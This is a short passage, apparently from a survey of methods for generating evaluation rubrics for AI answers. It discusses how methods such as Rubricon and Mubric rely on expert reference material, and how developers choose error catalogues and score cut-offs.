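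Reference material also contains expert work. Tkachenko and colleagues gave physicians' answers for HealthBench and experts' step-by-step reasoning for PRBench to Rubricon, so Rubricon's results on those benchmarks don't show how well it works without expert material. They gave the same material to the main competing methods, so the comparison with those methods is fair. FinProBench also relies on practitioners' documents and on its developers' decisions about which documents represent each occupation.

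In tests with planted errors, someone has to decide what counts as an error. Mubric took its catalogue of errors from response pairs that already had quality labels, and Farrow and colleagues revised theirs with clinicians. Developers also set the cut-offs, such as 60% in FinProBench, usually without consulting specialists in the field. These decisions take far less time than reviewing rubrics, but a mistake in one can affect every rubric, so experts should check them first.
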